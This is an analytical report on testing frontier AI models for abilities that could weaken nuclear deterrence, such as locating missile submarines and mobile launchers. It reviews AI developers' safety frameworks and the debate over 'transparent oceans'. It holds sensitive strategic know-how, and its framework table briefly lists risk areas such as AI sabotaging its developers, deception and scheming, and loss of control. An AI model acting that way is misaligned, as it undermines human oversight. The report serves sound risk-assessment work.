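# Testing frontier AI models for capabilities that could undermine nuclear deterrence

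## Background: how nuclear deterrence depends on hiding, and how AI models are tested for danger

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers and some governments test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, mainly the ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. AI might also cause harm by helping one state find the submarines and missile trucks that another state hides so that it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Whether anyone should test for that ability depends on how nuclear deterrence works and on what such tests can measure.

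### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to do something by making the consequences look too harmful or the action look too likely to fail. A state can threaten denial, meaning it will stop an attack from succeeding, or punishment, meaning it will hurt the attacker afterwards. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) draws this distinction and adds that a threat of punishment works only if the target believes it. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of punishment, because no state can reliably stop a large missile attack.

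The threat of punishment deters less if a first strike can destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Suppose two hostile states each keep a hundred missiles in the open. Whichever fires first can destroy the other's missiles and then has little to fear, so in a bad enough crisis each has a reason to fire first and knows the other does too. If each state instead hides twenty of its missiles, firing first destroys eighty and leaves twenty to be fired at the attacker's cities. The hidden missiles give each state what strategists call a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

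In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said that a first strike "would be suicidal" as long as two nuclear powers can each credibly do unacceptable damage in return. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, added that the United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and stronger conventional forces, yet can press Russia only so far on matters that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war over. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that nuclear weapons seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's homeland. Scholars disagree about how much else nuclear threats can achieve, a debate that Schwartz and Horowitz review.

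Attacks aimed at an opponent's nuclear forces instead of its cities are called counterforce. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that such an attack could start and finish a war between great powers within hours. Strategists dispute how much an attacker would gain by destroying most of an arsenal but missing a few weapons.

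### Silos, submarines and trucks

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds a missile. Foreign analysts can find new silo fields in satellite pictures and count them, so the missiles can't rely on being hidden. They survive because the shafts are strong, because there are many of them, and because their owner may launch the missiles before the attacker's warheads land. A single incoming missile that carries several independently aimed warheads can destroy missiles in up to ten silos, so leaders may feel pressed to fire early in a crisis (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Russia and the United States have for decades given this vulnerability as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. China seems to be moving the same way. The US Department of Defense assesses that Chinese satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and get a warning to a command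 centre within three to four minutes.

A ballistic missile submarine, which carries long-range nuclear missiles, is protected by being hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and modern boats are so quiet that nuclear submarines have sometimes collided underwater. Winter-Levy put one submarine's load at up to 200 warheads, but the estimates of Kristensen and Korda imply 80 to 100 for a US submarine on a normal patrol, with four or five warheads on each of 20 missiles. Even the lower estimate would let a single surviving submarine retaliate on a large scale.

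A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries and fires a nuclear missile. Its crew hides it under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and moves it in short bursts, often at night or beneath cloud. Aircraft on the ground are easy to damage and their locations are known, so they survive by scattering to other airfields or taking off rather than by hiding. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's roughly 67 long-range bombers in 2025, leaving about 60, and Russia spread many of its bombers across more bases that year.

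The nine nuclear-armed states combine these methods in very different proportions. The table below shows Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, made for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The rows for the United States and Russia exclude shorter-range weapons.

| State | Submarines | Land-based missile launchers | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 400, in silos | 65 |
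| Russia | 13 | 324, silo and mobile together | 60 |
| China | 6 | 775, silo and mobile together | 20 |
| France | 4 | none | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | none | none |
| India | 3 | 88 | 48 |
| Pakistan | none | 126 | 36 |
| Israel | 5, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles | 50 | 50 |
| North Korea | none operational | total unknown | none listed |

Britain depends on hiding more completely than any other country. It always keeps one submarine at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard, and has no land-based nuclear weapons to fall back on. The United States has no mobile land-based launchers because, as Winter-Levy explained, the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highways. About 970 of its roughly 1,670 deployed long-range warheads are on submarines. Russia and China use both submarines and trucks, though only 72 of China's 620 or so warheads belong to its submarines. In peacetime,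 China probably stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles, so its trucks would not be much of a deterrent until they were ordered to load and move out. China's 775 launchers also overstate its nuclear force, since 300 of them fire a missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and only about a third of those 300 seem to have a nuclear role.

According to *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013), every nuclear-armed state at the time had road-mobile missiles, ballistic missile submarines or both. These weapons were generally less accurate than fixed ones and carried smaller payloads. Acton presumed that states accepted these drawbacks largely because the weapons were more likely to survive an attack.

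Some scholars think both kinds of protection are weakening. Lieber argues in *The New Era of Counterforce* that more accurate weapons have undercut hardening and better remote sensing has undercut concealment. Even if this trend is real, it doesn't settle whether one state could disarm a particular rival at a particular time. Leitenberg (2026) objects to saying flatly that a counterforce capability does or does not exist. The answer depends on how accurate and powerful the attacker's weapons are, how far the defender has hardened or dispersed its own, and whether the attacker's forces have already been hit.

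### Strategic stability

This hiding protects what is usually called strategic stability, a term people use loosely. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union defined it as the absence of incentives for any country to launch a first nuclear strike. Trenin (2019), in *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, considers that definition out of date and wants to widen it to cover any military confrontation between nuclear powers. The narrow sense often includes a second condition, that neither side has an incentive to build up its nuclear arms; Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, gives both conditions. In a broader sense the term means that nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all, and in the broadest, that they live in harmony.

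The narrow sense matters most here because the ability to find hidden weapons directly affects it. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the mechanism in 1960. If striking first brings an advantage, each side's fear of being struck gives it a reason to strike, which increases the other side's fear. Schelling did not think most wars start this way, though critics of the concept have often attacked it as if he did. Acton replies that wars have political causes, but that once relations are bad enough for nuclear use to be a real possibility, it is much better if nobody feels rushed.

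Acton's definition counts perceived incentives as well as real ones, and covers any change a state makes to its nuclear forces because it fears that an adversary might use nuclear weapons first. Such changes can take anywhere from minutes to years. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister Lin Biao put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent attack. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to its east coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. Nikita Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that American planners had studied a first strike the previous summer. The feared strike did not come in any of these cases. A state that merely believes a rival's AI can find its launchers might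 react in similar ways, such as by sending trucks out early or letting junior officers launch on their own authority. Winter-Levy warned that such moves raise the risk of accidents.

### Ways to take away retaliation

Lalwani described three ways for a state to undermine a rival's second strike. It could destroy the whole arsenal in one blow, which strategists call a splendid first strike. To do that, it would have to know the location of every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. It could disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications, the networks through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Or it could build missile defences good enough that the rival's remaining weapons no longer deterred an attack.

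Command networks are hard to silence completely. The US network has more than 150 separate systems, and some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground. Some states have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy recalled as a device for triggering retaliation automatically. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, however, the system, once switched on, passed authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker if it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and found that the link to the leadership no longer worked. Winter-Levy thought cyberattack was the most plausible way for AI to affect command networks, and that it might delay a response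 while the attacker hunted for submarines and launchers.

The odds are worse for missile defence. The defender has less than half an hour to track what may be hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys, and hit them. A decoy often costs much less than an interceptor.

The abilities discussed below all belong to the first of these routes, destroying the arsenal. They are sensor fusion (combining data from different kinds of sensor into one estimate of what is where), analysing ocean surveillance data, and targeting mobile forces. This report covers command networks and missile defence only where they relate to the search for hidden weapons.

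### How testers look for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The industry's fullest public description of the process is probably *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop frontier models. The sequence it describes is simple, though the Forum called it a snapshot of a fast-moving practice.

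Testers start from a feared harm and work out with outside experts how it could happen, who would do it, what those people already know, and what stops them now. For example, nobody can directly test whether an amateur could make a biological weapon with a model's help, so testers choose a substitute task. If the experts think amateurs fail mostly because they lack laboratory skill, the task might be to follow a laboratory procedure with the model as a coach. A more ambitious test safely imitates a longer part of the process.

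Evaluators next draw out the model's full ability, a step they call elicitation. A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill, but it can also mean that the model refused to answer, that the question was badly worded, or that the developer had not finished training the model. Confusing these explanations would lead evaluators to pass a model that a more patient user could misuse, so they try many phrasings and separate refusals from failures before recording a score.

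A model can score well on a quiz without being dangerous, because it may only repeat what people could find in any library. The danger depends on uplift, which is how much better someone does with the model than with the other means available. To measure it, testers give the same task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without. In an invented example, if 10 out of 50 novices finish using only the internet, and 20 out of 50 finish using both the internet and the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a doubling of the success rate. Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so developers often begin with automated question sets, and may stop there if the new model is plainly weaker than one they have already judged safe.

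The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said in advance that it will add safeguards or restrict the model. The Frontier Model Forum paraphrases one threshold that recurs in company policies as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some policies tie a fixed set of safeguards to the threshold. Others call for a second assessment with the safeguards in place before the developer decides whether to release the model.

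Only a state could attempt a disarming strike, and unlike the amateur in this example, it would have its own satellites, submarines, analysts and secret data. In a test, the group working without the model would therefore be far stronger than fifty novices with an internet connection. If a state fills the ocean with sensors, rivals can see it and respond. But if it instead gets much better at reading data it already collects, Winter-Levy observed, other states may not know that anything has changed. That is a reason to want an early signal, and it raises the question of whether dangerous-capability evaluations should cover abilities that threaten the forces a state keeps for retaliation.

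## What is tested now, and why these capabilities are left out

No leading AI developer lists the ability to find another state's nuclear forces among the dangers it tests for. Developers publish these lists in frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they watch for and their capability thresholds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

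### What the frameworks cover

The table below compares five of these frameworks with a Chinese one. The first three rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The rows for Meta and xAI show what METR recorded in December 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the Chinese framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

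| Developer | Version | Risk areas | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; AI systems that sabotage their users or developers; automated research and development | No threshold |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | CBRN; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and loss of human control | Part of CBRN |
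| Meta | As of December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Not listed |
| xAI | As of December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Part of CBRN |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | July 2025 | Cyberattack; biological and chemical weapons; persuasion and manipulation; uncontrolled AI research; deception and scheming; self-replication; collusion between AI systems | Not listed |

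OpenAI's list is the most likely to change soon. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the top threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. The events behind the revision all concern cyberattack, so they give little reason to expect a new category for nuclear forces. Google DeepMind has kept to its list. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has chapters on CBRN, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control.

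Four of the seven areas on the Chinese list concern what an AI system might do on its own, a larger share than on most of the American lists. China has as much reason as any country to worry about a rival locating its truck-mounted missiles, but the Chinese list leaves this out too, so the omission is not limited to American companies.

Only two of the six lists are meant to cover nuclear weapons. OpenAI places nuclear and radiological risks in a second group, its Research Categories, which it studies without holding models to a threshold. Anthropic's thresholds still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the end of 2025, but the version in force since July 2026 names only chemical and biological weapons.

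### What "nuclear" means in these tests

Developers that test for nuclear risks worry that a model will help someone build a nuclear weapon or misuse radioactive material. Google DeepMind describes the risk as a model assisting in "the development, preparation, and/or execution" of a CBRN threat. The company sets its threshold at uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", which excludes any state with the satellites and submarines to attempt a disarming strike, even though "execution" could literally include one state's nuclear strike on another. METR quotes a similar passage from Microsoft, which grades models by how much they help a person with a science degree, or an expert with a doctorate, develop such a weapon.

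The industry's joint work has the same focus. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* brings member companies and specialists in nuclear security, non-proliferation and disarmament together to develop shared descriptions of the threats, tests and safeguards. Its example of misuse is a malicious actor targeting a site that processes nuclear or radiological material. Missile submarines, mobile launchers and deterrence do not appear in the public description. Because publishing could help an attacker, the Forum releases material from this work only after experts have reviewed it, so its members might have discussed more than they have made public.

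Anthropic's nuclear safeguards work in a similar way. Its classifier, a program that sorts conversations, separates worrying exchanges about nuclear topics from ordinary questions about education, medicine or research. In a test on invented conversations, it caught almost 95 per cent of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms, and Anthropic offered it to other companies. The test measured how well the classifier recognises worrying conversations, not whether a model could analyse military sensor data.

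Google DeepMind's CBRN tests would therefore flag a model that could guide an amateur through building a crude nuclear device. None of them tests whether a model could help a navy locate a rival's submarines, so they would not flag that ability.

### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI has published criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability qualifies only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

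Other developers use parts of the same test. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the smallest set of abilities the model would need. It also commits to keep checking whether other areas belong in the framework. In a passage that METR reproduces, Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, which is a demanding version of OpenAI's novelty condition.

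Anthropic has come closest to including military abilities. One of its thresholds concerns AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or disrupt the global balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the policy calls for evaluations only of AI research, because the company expects AI systems to be strongest there, finds the field easier to assess than the others, and argues that automated AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

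This makes AI research an early warning for other capabilities, but the warning may come late. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automation. A model could become very good at reading satellite images well before either happened. Anthropic can test more than the policy requires, and a later section describes its evaluations of September 2026. The company must also explain in its regular risk reports how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, so it could add a new one without rewriting the policy.

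### Applying the criteria to hidden nuclear forces

Targeting mobile launchers comes closest of the three abilities to meeting OpenAI's five conditions. The case that ocean surveillance meets them is weaker, mostly because outsiders can't measure it. Sensor fusion is better treated as part of the other two abilities than as a separate danger.

**Severity.** A nuclear war would exceed any threshold of harm in these frameworks. Anthropic's idea of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which describes the collapse of deterrence fairly well. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes capability assessments as a search for severe harms, "especially those related to national security". The severity condition concerns only the size of the harm. A sceptic can object that finding a submarine kills nobody and that many political decisions lie between the finding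 and a war, but that objection is about likelihood.

To find and destroy a rival's hidden missiles, a state needs sensors that detect traces of them, analysis that turns those traces into locations, and weapons that arrive before the missiles move. A general-purpose model could contribute most directly to the analysis. It would change the danger much more by removing a bottleneck, which is what evaluators call an obstacle holding the state back, than by improving a step the state can already do.

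A shortage of analysts could plausibly limit the search for mobile launchers, because satellites can produce more pictures than people have time to study. It is less clear that this limits the search for submarines, because better analysis won't find a boat if the sensors have recorded no trace of it. The next two sections cover the evidence on each.

Sensor fusion has many peaceful uses, from air traffic control to disaster relief, so a testing area of that name would cover a great deal of harmless work. Google DeepMind already assesses reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding as cross-cutting abilities that contribute to several risks, and it could assess sensor fusion the same way.

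**Measurement.** A safe substitute task for finding hidden forces would need realistic data and a known right answer, and states keep both secret. Mobile launchers are the easiest of the three to study in public because companies sell satellite imagery. Navies hold most of the relevant ocean recordings. Civilian data for fusion is plentiful, but nobody in it is trying to hide, so a high score might not predict success against an opponent that uses decoys and concealment. Under OpenAI's rule, the measurability condition alone could keep ocean surveillance off the list, however severe the danger.

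Developers measure uplift against baselines suited to an outsider with an internet connection. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, compares a novice using the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. A nuclear-armed state can do much more than such an outsider without the model's help, and a company cannot know how much more.

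Even a known amount of uplift would be hard to interpret. Suppose a state can already locate 10 of a rival's 20 hidden missiles, and a model helps it locate 12. Eight would survive an attack, and the rival could still retaliate. If the model instead raises the number from 18 to 20, none would survive. The model helps locate two more missiles in both cases, but the rival loses its second-strike capability only when all 20 are found. Biological weapons are different, since each additional person who can make one adds to the danger, whatever others can do.

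**Speed and reversibility.** A disarming strike would be over within hours and nobody could undo it. But the improvement in detection that made it possible might take years, giving the side hiding its weapons time to move them more often, add decoys or build more missiles. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that could help with cyberattacks, partly because defenders can adapt. The same reasoning would make better detection look less dangerous, but only if the hiding side noticed the improvement, and it might not if only its rival's analysis had improved.

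### The objection that the actor is a state

These criteria leave out the more basic difficulty that current tests are designed around a terrorist or a criminal, while only a state could use the abilities discussed here. VCDNP (2025), a Vienna centre for disarmament and non-proliferation, describes the recent debate over frontier AI as being about a "criminal or malicious actor" who wants weapons of mass destruction. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard for CBRN tests, which also measures how much a model helps a "non-expert actor" compared with public tools. Even the "well-resourced team" in Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons has only millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities, whereas a single missile submarine costs billions.

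The difference affects what a developer could do with a bad result. When a model crosses a biological weapons threshold, the company trains it to refuse certain requests, monitors conversations and bans suspicious accounts. These measures work because an amateur has no good substitute for the model. A nuclear-armed state would be unlikely to upload secret sonar recordings to a public chatbot. It could instead run a model on its own computers, train a specialised one, or buy one under contract from an AI company that also serves the public. Blocking public questions about missile trucks would also inconvenience journalists and arms control researchers, who use satellite pictures to check government claims.

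A company can write a threshold with a government in mind. In March 2025, Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help the CBRN programmes of "moderately resourced" states, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026). But the July 2026 policy contains no such threshold for weapons, and it specifies that the teams it covers should be realistic threat actors. State-backed users now appear in the row on automated research, where Anthropic recommends that developers show that even users backed by "top-tier states" won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone.

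### Why a test might still be useful

States do use commercial models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military ties had adapted Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, into a tool for processing intelligence. Neither example involves a search for nuclear forces, but they show that a military may prefer adapting a company's model to building its own. The company's tests would then give some indication of what the military's model can do. A developer could also use test results to decide which uses to allow in a contract with a defence ministry, which is a separate decision from what to block for the public.

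Someone could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or obtain them legally if the developer publishes them. They could then run the model privately and may be able to remove its safeguards. Developers decide how well to protect the weights partly by considering who would want to steal them. Google DeepMind recommends moderate security at its CBRN threshold because the groups that would gain most are unlikely to be skilled at such theft. A model that could help find nuclear missiles would attract the intelligence services of major powers, which are the most capable of stealing it. A developer that has never tested for this ability could therefore protect the model too lightly, or publish the weights and be unable to take them back.

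Tests would help most with security when one developer is well ahead, and least when several countries have equally capable models. If a rival state already has an equally good model, it gains almost nothing by stealing another. Google DeepMind similarly allows for weaker protection when other companies' models are just as capable and less well guarded, because one more such model adds little risk.

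A test can also give warning of a danger that its author cannot prevent, so that others have time to prepare. The objection weakens this reason for testing the least. Developers already accept the idea for other risks. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and to share proposals for early detection and response with policymakers. Google DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses a serious risk that the company has not managed to contain. A US government testing taskforce has a wider remit than the company frameworks and might be a natural recipient of such warnings.

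It matters little which government first learns of a biological danger, because almost all of them want the same outcome. But a government warned about a capability that could undermine nuclear deterrence may also be the one best placed to use it. If an American company privately told Washington that its model was good at locating mobile launchers, officials might protect American forces, seek an agreement with Moscow and Beijing, or use the model to find launchers. Publishing the result would give Russia and China time to adapt, but it could also frighten them into sending launchers out early or loosening control over who may fire.

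## Ocean surveillance: what AI could add to the search for submarines

Recent specialist studies expect AI to improve the search for missile submarines only slightly. Other writers predict that the oceans will become "transparent", leaving submarines unable to hide. The two groups disagree mainly about whether satellites can find submarines at all, who gains more from new technology, and how much AI will speed up research.

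### Why submarines are hard to find

Navies search for submarines mainly by sound, because seawater is almost opaque to radar. Sound travels a long way under water, but the sea distorts it and adds plenty of noise. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier while submarines are getting quieter. A submarine can also stay down for months, so searchers can't wait for it to surface.

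Passive sonar listens for the sounds a submarine makes, while active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) judges that passive sonar is becoming less effective as submarines get quieter, despite better equipment and software. Stefanick has worked on undersea warfare since 1985 and is now affiliated with the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation.

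To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker has to hear every missile submarine at sea, distinguish its sound from those of other vessels and decoys, and keep track of all the submarines at the same time until the weapons arrive. Noise, mistakes or deception can make any of these steps fail.

How hard a missile submarine is to find also depends on which country operates it. American missile submarines patrol alone in the open Atlantic and Pacific, where their main protection is the size of the search area. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, and many of their routes to the open ocean pass near US allies. Both countries keep their missile submarines closer to home, in defended waters known as bastions. An attacker has less water to search there, but has to search it among hostile aircraft, ships and mines.

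### Why specialists expect only a small gain

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), published in *International Security*, is the most recent detailed study. It examines the technologies that feature most in predictions of transparent oceans: quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez judges that only one application improves detection, the use of AI to process signals from passive sonar. He calls this advance evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. Harvard's Belfer Center, in its summary of the study, limits this finding to forces that can survive today, so it does not cover fleets that are already easy to follow.

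Stefanick explains that a program tuned to catch fainter sounds also raises more false alarms, and that no program can fully make up for a quieter submarine in a noisier sea. Neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI, can beat older methods at particular sonar tasks if they have enough training data. They do best when engineers combine them with knowledge of ocean physics and conventional signal processing. But the published systems still perform worse as the signal gets weaker relative to background noise, and Stefanick found no thorough analysis of how well they work when conditions change from place to place.

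The US Department of Defense cleared Stefanick's article for release in February 2024, so much of what it reports about AI is now old. Today's models could probably help engineers write better sonar software than the programs Stefanick reviewed. But they still could not recover a sound that no sensor picked up, so Stefanick's argument about this limit holds up better than the survey of methods. Sanchez reached a similar conclusion two years later.

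Poor underwater communication is a separate obstacle. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), by Bruce Jones and David Victor, accepts that the AI revolution is real but finds that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent. According to the news summary *Media Monitor* (2026), their main argument concerns "kill webs", which militaries hope to build on land and in the air by linking sensors, computers and weapons so that one device can find a target and another can strike it. Underwater links are too poor for this to work well, so Jones and Victor expect stealth to matter more than connectivity there.

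Jones made the same point about underwater drones to O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*. Physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much" anyone can communicate with a drone at a distance. A drone that hears something may therefore be unable to report it promptly, however good its software is. The Orca, a large American underwater drone, is also about five years behind schedule.

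Navies are nonetheless pursuing the improvement that Sanchez takes seriously. The US Navy tried out an AI-powered sonar system for hunting submarines at the Rim of the Pacific exercise in summer 2026 (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). Operators can retrain the system quickly, according to Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026). Quick retraining would help with the changing conditions that worried Stefanick. But the trial shows only that the Navy wants such a system, and gives little evidence of how it would perform against a missile submarine trying to stay hidden in the open ocean.

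### The case for transparent oceans

The opposing view rests on the growing number of sensors as well as on AI. Gottemoeller (2021) argues in *The Standstill Conundrum* that sensors everywhere, combined with the analysis of very large data sets, make it possible to detect retaliatory forces reliably, including submarines and mobile missiles. She adds that this matters to smaller nuclear powers. Britain and France have never tried to match Russia's arsenal, because a small force can still deter if it can survive a first strike. If they lost confidence that their submarines could survive, they would lose the main reason for keeping so few weapons.

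*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), by the Australian researchers Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, examined whether future science and technology would make the oceans transparent. It concluded that by the 2050s the best efforts to hide submarines would only reduce the chance of detection from "very likely to likely". David Stupples, an engineering professor, argued in Asia Times that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are reducing the advantage submarines had when hunters relied mainly on listening.

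Chinese defence scientists have produced a more dramatic figure, which Chen reported in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*. Even if accurate, a 5 per cent survival chance would not be low enough for a disarming strike, though it would be a great advantage in a conventional war. If a state has ten missile submarines at sea and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is about 40 per cent, and one is enough to destroy many cities.

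In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's "Transparent Ocean" plan would connect sensors from the seabed to space and use AI to combine their data. Chinese military writers call the AI layer the "Deep Blue Brain". Horowitz judged that China has the ambition but not yet the capacity, since most of the system is still in research or at the prototype stage. He also thought AI was unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating under water is so difficult, but he warned that public information is limited and his conclusions are tentative.

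Horowitz worries more about the waters near China, where geography makes detection easier and the country could build a dense surveillance network. American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, would be most at risk there, and they would matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. American missile submarines can stay in the open ocean and have little need to enter those waters, so China could build much of what it wants without weakening the American nuclear deterrent. The network would also make Chinese retaliation more secure by helping China detect American submarines approaching its own missile submarines.

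### Physics, cost and time

Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher, makes the most direct argument that AI could overcome all this. He claims that large constellations of satellites could sweep the oceans and expose many submarines. He sees cost as the obstacle, and thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s (a later section examines this argument). He concedes that satellites would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily. Following the submarine would require underwater drones, which still struggle to operate on their own.

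Sanchez did not find that space-based sensors improve detection, and Stefanick sees little promise over the next 20 years in tracking missile submarines from space. If they are right, cheaper satellites won't make much difference, because launching more of them doesn't help if none can detect a submarine at its patrol depth. Pimpale relies on research in which detection worked under certain conditions, but an attacker would need it to work in nearly all conditions, against crews who know about the satellites and can change how they operate. On present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger argument about the physics.

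Cost would matter much more if the physics favoured detection. Stefanick expects a campaign against American missile submarines to require enormous spending, with a very uncertain outcome. Pimpale assumes that one state gets far ahead in AI, so that its costs fall while its rival's don't. Without such a lead, cheaper engineering would help both sides, and the defender could spend its savings on quieter submarines and more decoys.

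The forecasts differ most on timing. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for more than 20 years. A Hoover Institution study describes the late 2030s and 2040s as highly uncertain, but forecasts that the contest between hiding and finding submarines will continue for decades. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a state could become able to disarm its rivals within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

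Forecasts that look decades ahead usually assume that research will continue at roughly its past speed. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. A decade would then bring a century's worth of advances, and the newest American missile submarines would face detection technology their designers had not planned for. They present this as an illustration rather than a prediction, and say the technical uncertainties are currently too large for anyone to estimate such effects.

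This seems to me a more serious difficulty for the sceptics than anything about satellites.

Faster research can't change the physics of seawater, but it could lead sooner to a sensor that nobody has yet thought of. OpenAI staff chose undersea sensing as their opening example, although the company's safety framework has no threshold for it.

### Countermeasures

The side hiding its submarines will respond to whatever the searching side builds. It can jam sensors, sabotage those in contested waters or deploy large numbers of decoys. A simple decoy plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Stefanick expects AI to improve on such decoys by generating realistic fake signals, but not to transform them.

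Stefanick goes further, arguing that new technology will help the hiding side more. A state can install and maintain sensors far more easily in its own waters than across a distant ocean. It also knows where its own submarines are, so it can record them continuously in a bastion and label the recordings correctly, which makes them better training data for AI. Bradbury and colleagues instead expect hiding to fall behind finding. Stefanick's case is stronger for Russia and China, which can defend a limited area, than for a state whose submarines rely on the open ocean alone. For the United States, he relies more on the scale of the search and on how hard it would be for a rival to build an ocean-wide sensor network in secret.

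Pimpale replies that a state with much better AI could respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. That is possible, but the state would also need to know that its response had worked. Its rival only needs to create enough doubt to make an attack look reckless, and decoys can do that even if some of them fail.

But defenders can only counter a threat they notice, and the one AI application that Sanchez credits with a real gain is among the hardest to notice because it changes only software. A small gain would matter most to a country like Britain, which may have only one missile submarine at sea.

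### When the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines

One country has had a large advantage in submarine hunting before. Winter-Levy said that for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union had no matching advantage. The CIA judged in 1972 that the Soviet Navy probably considered trailing Western missile submarines a "risky and unworkable scheme".

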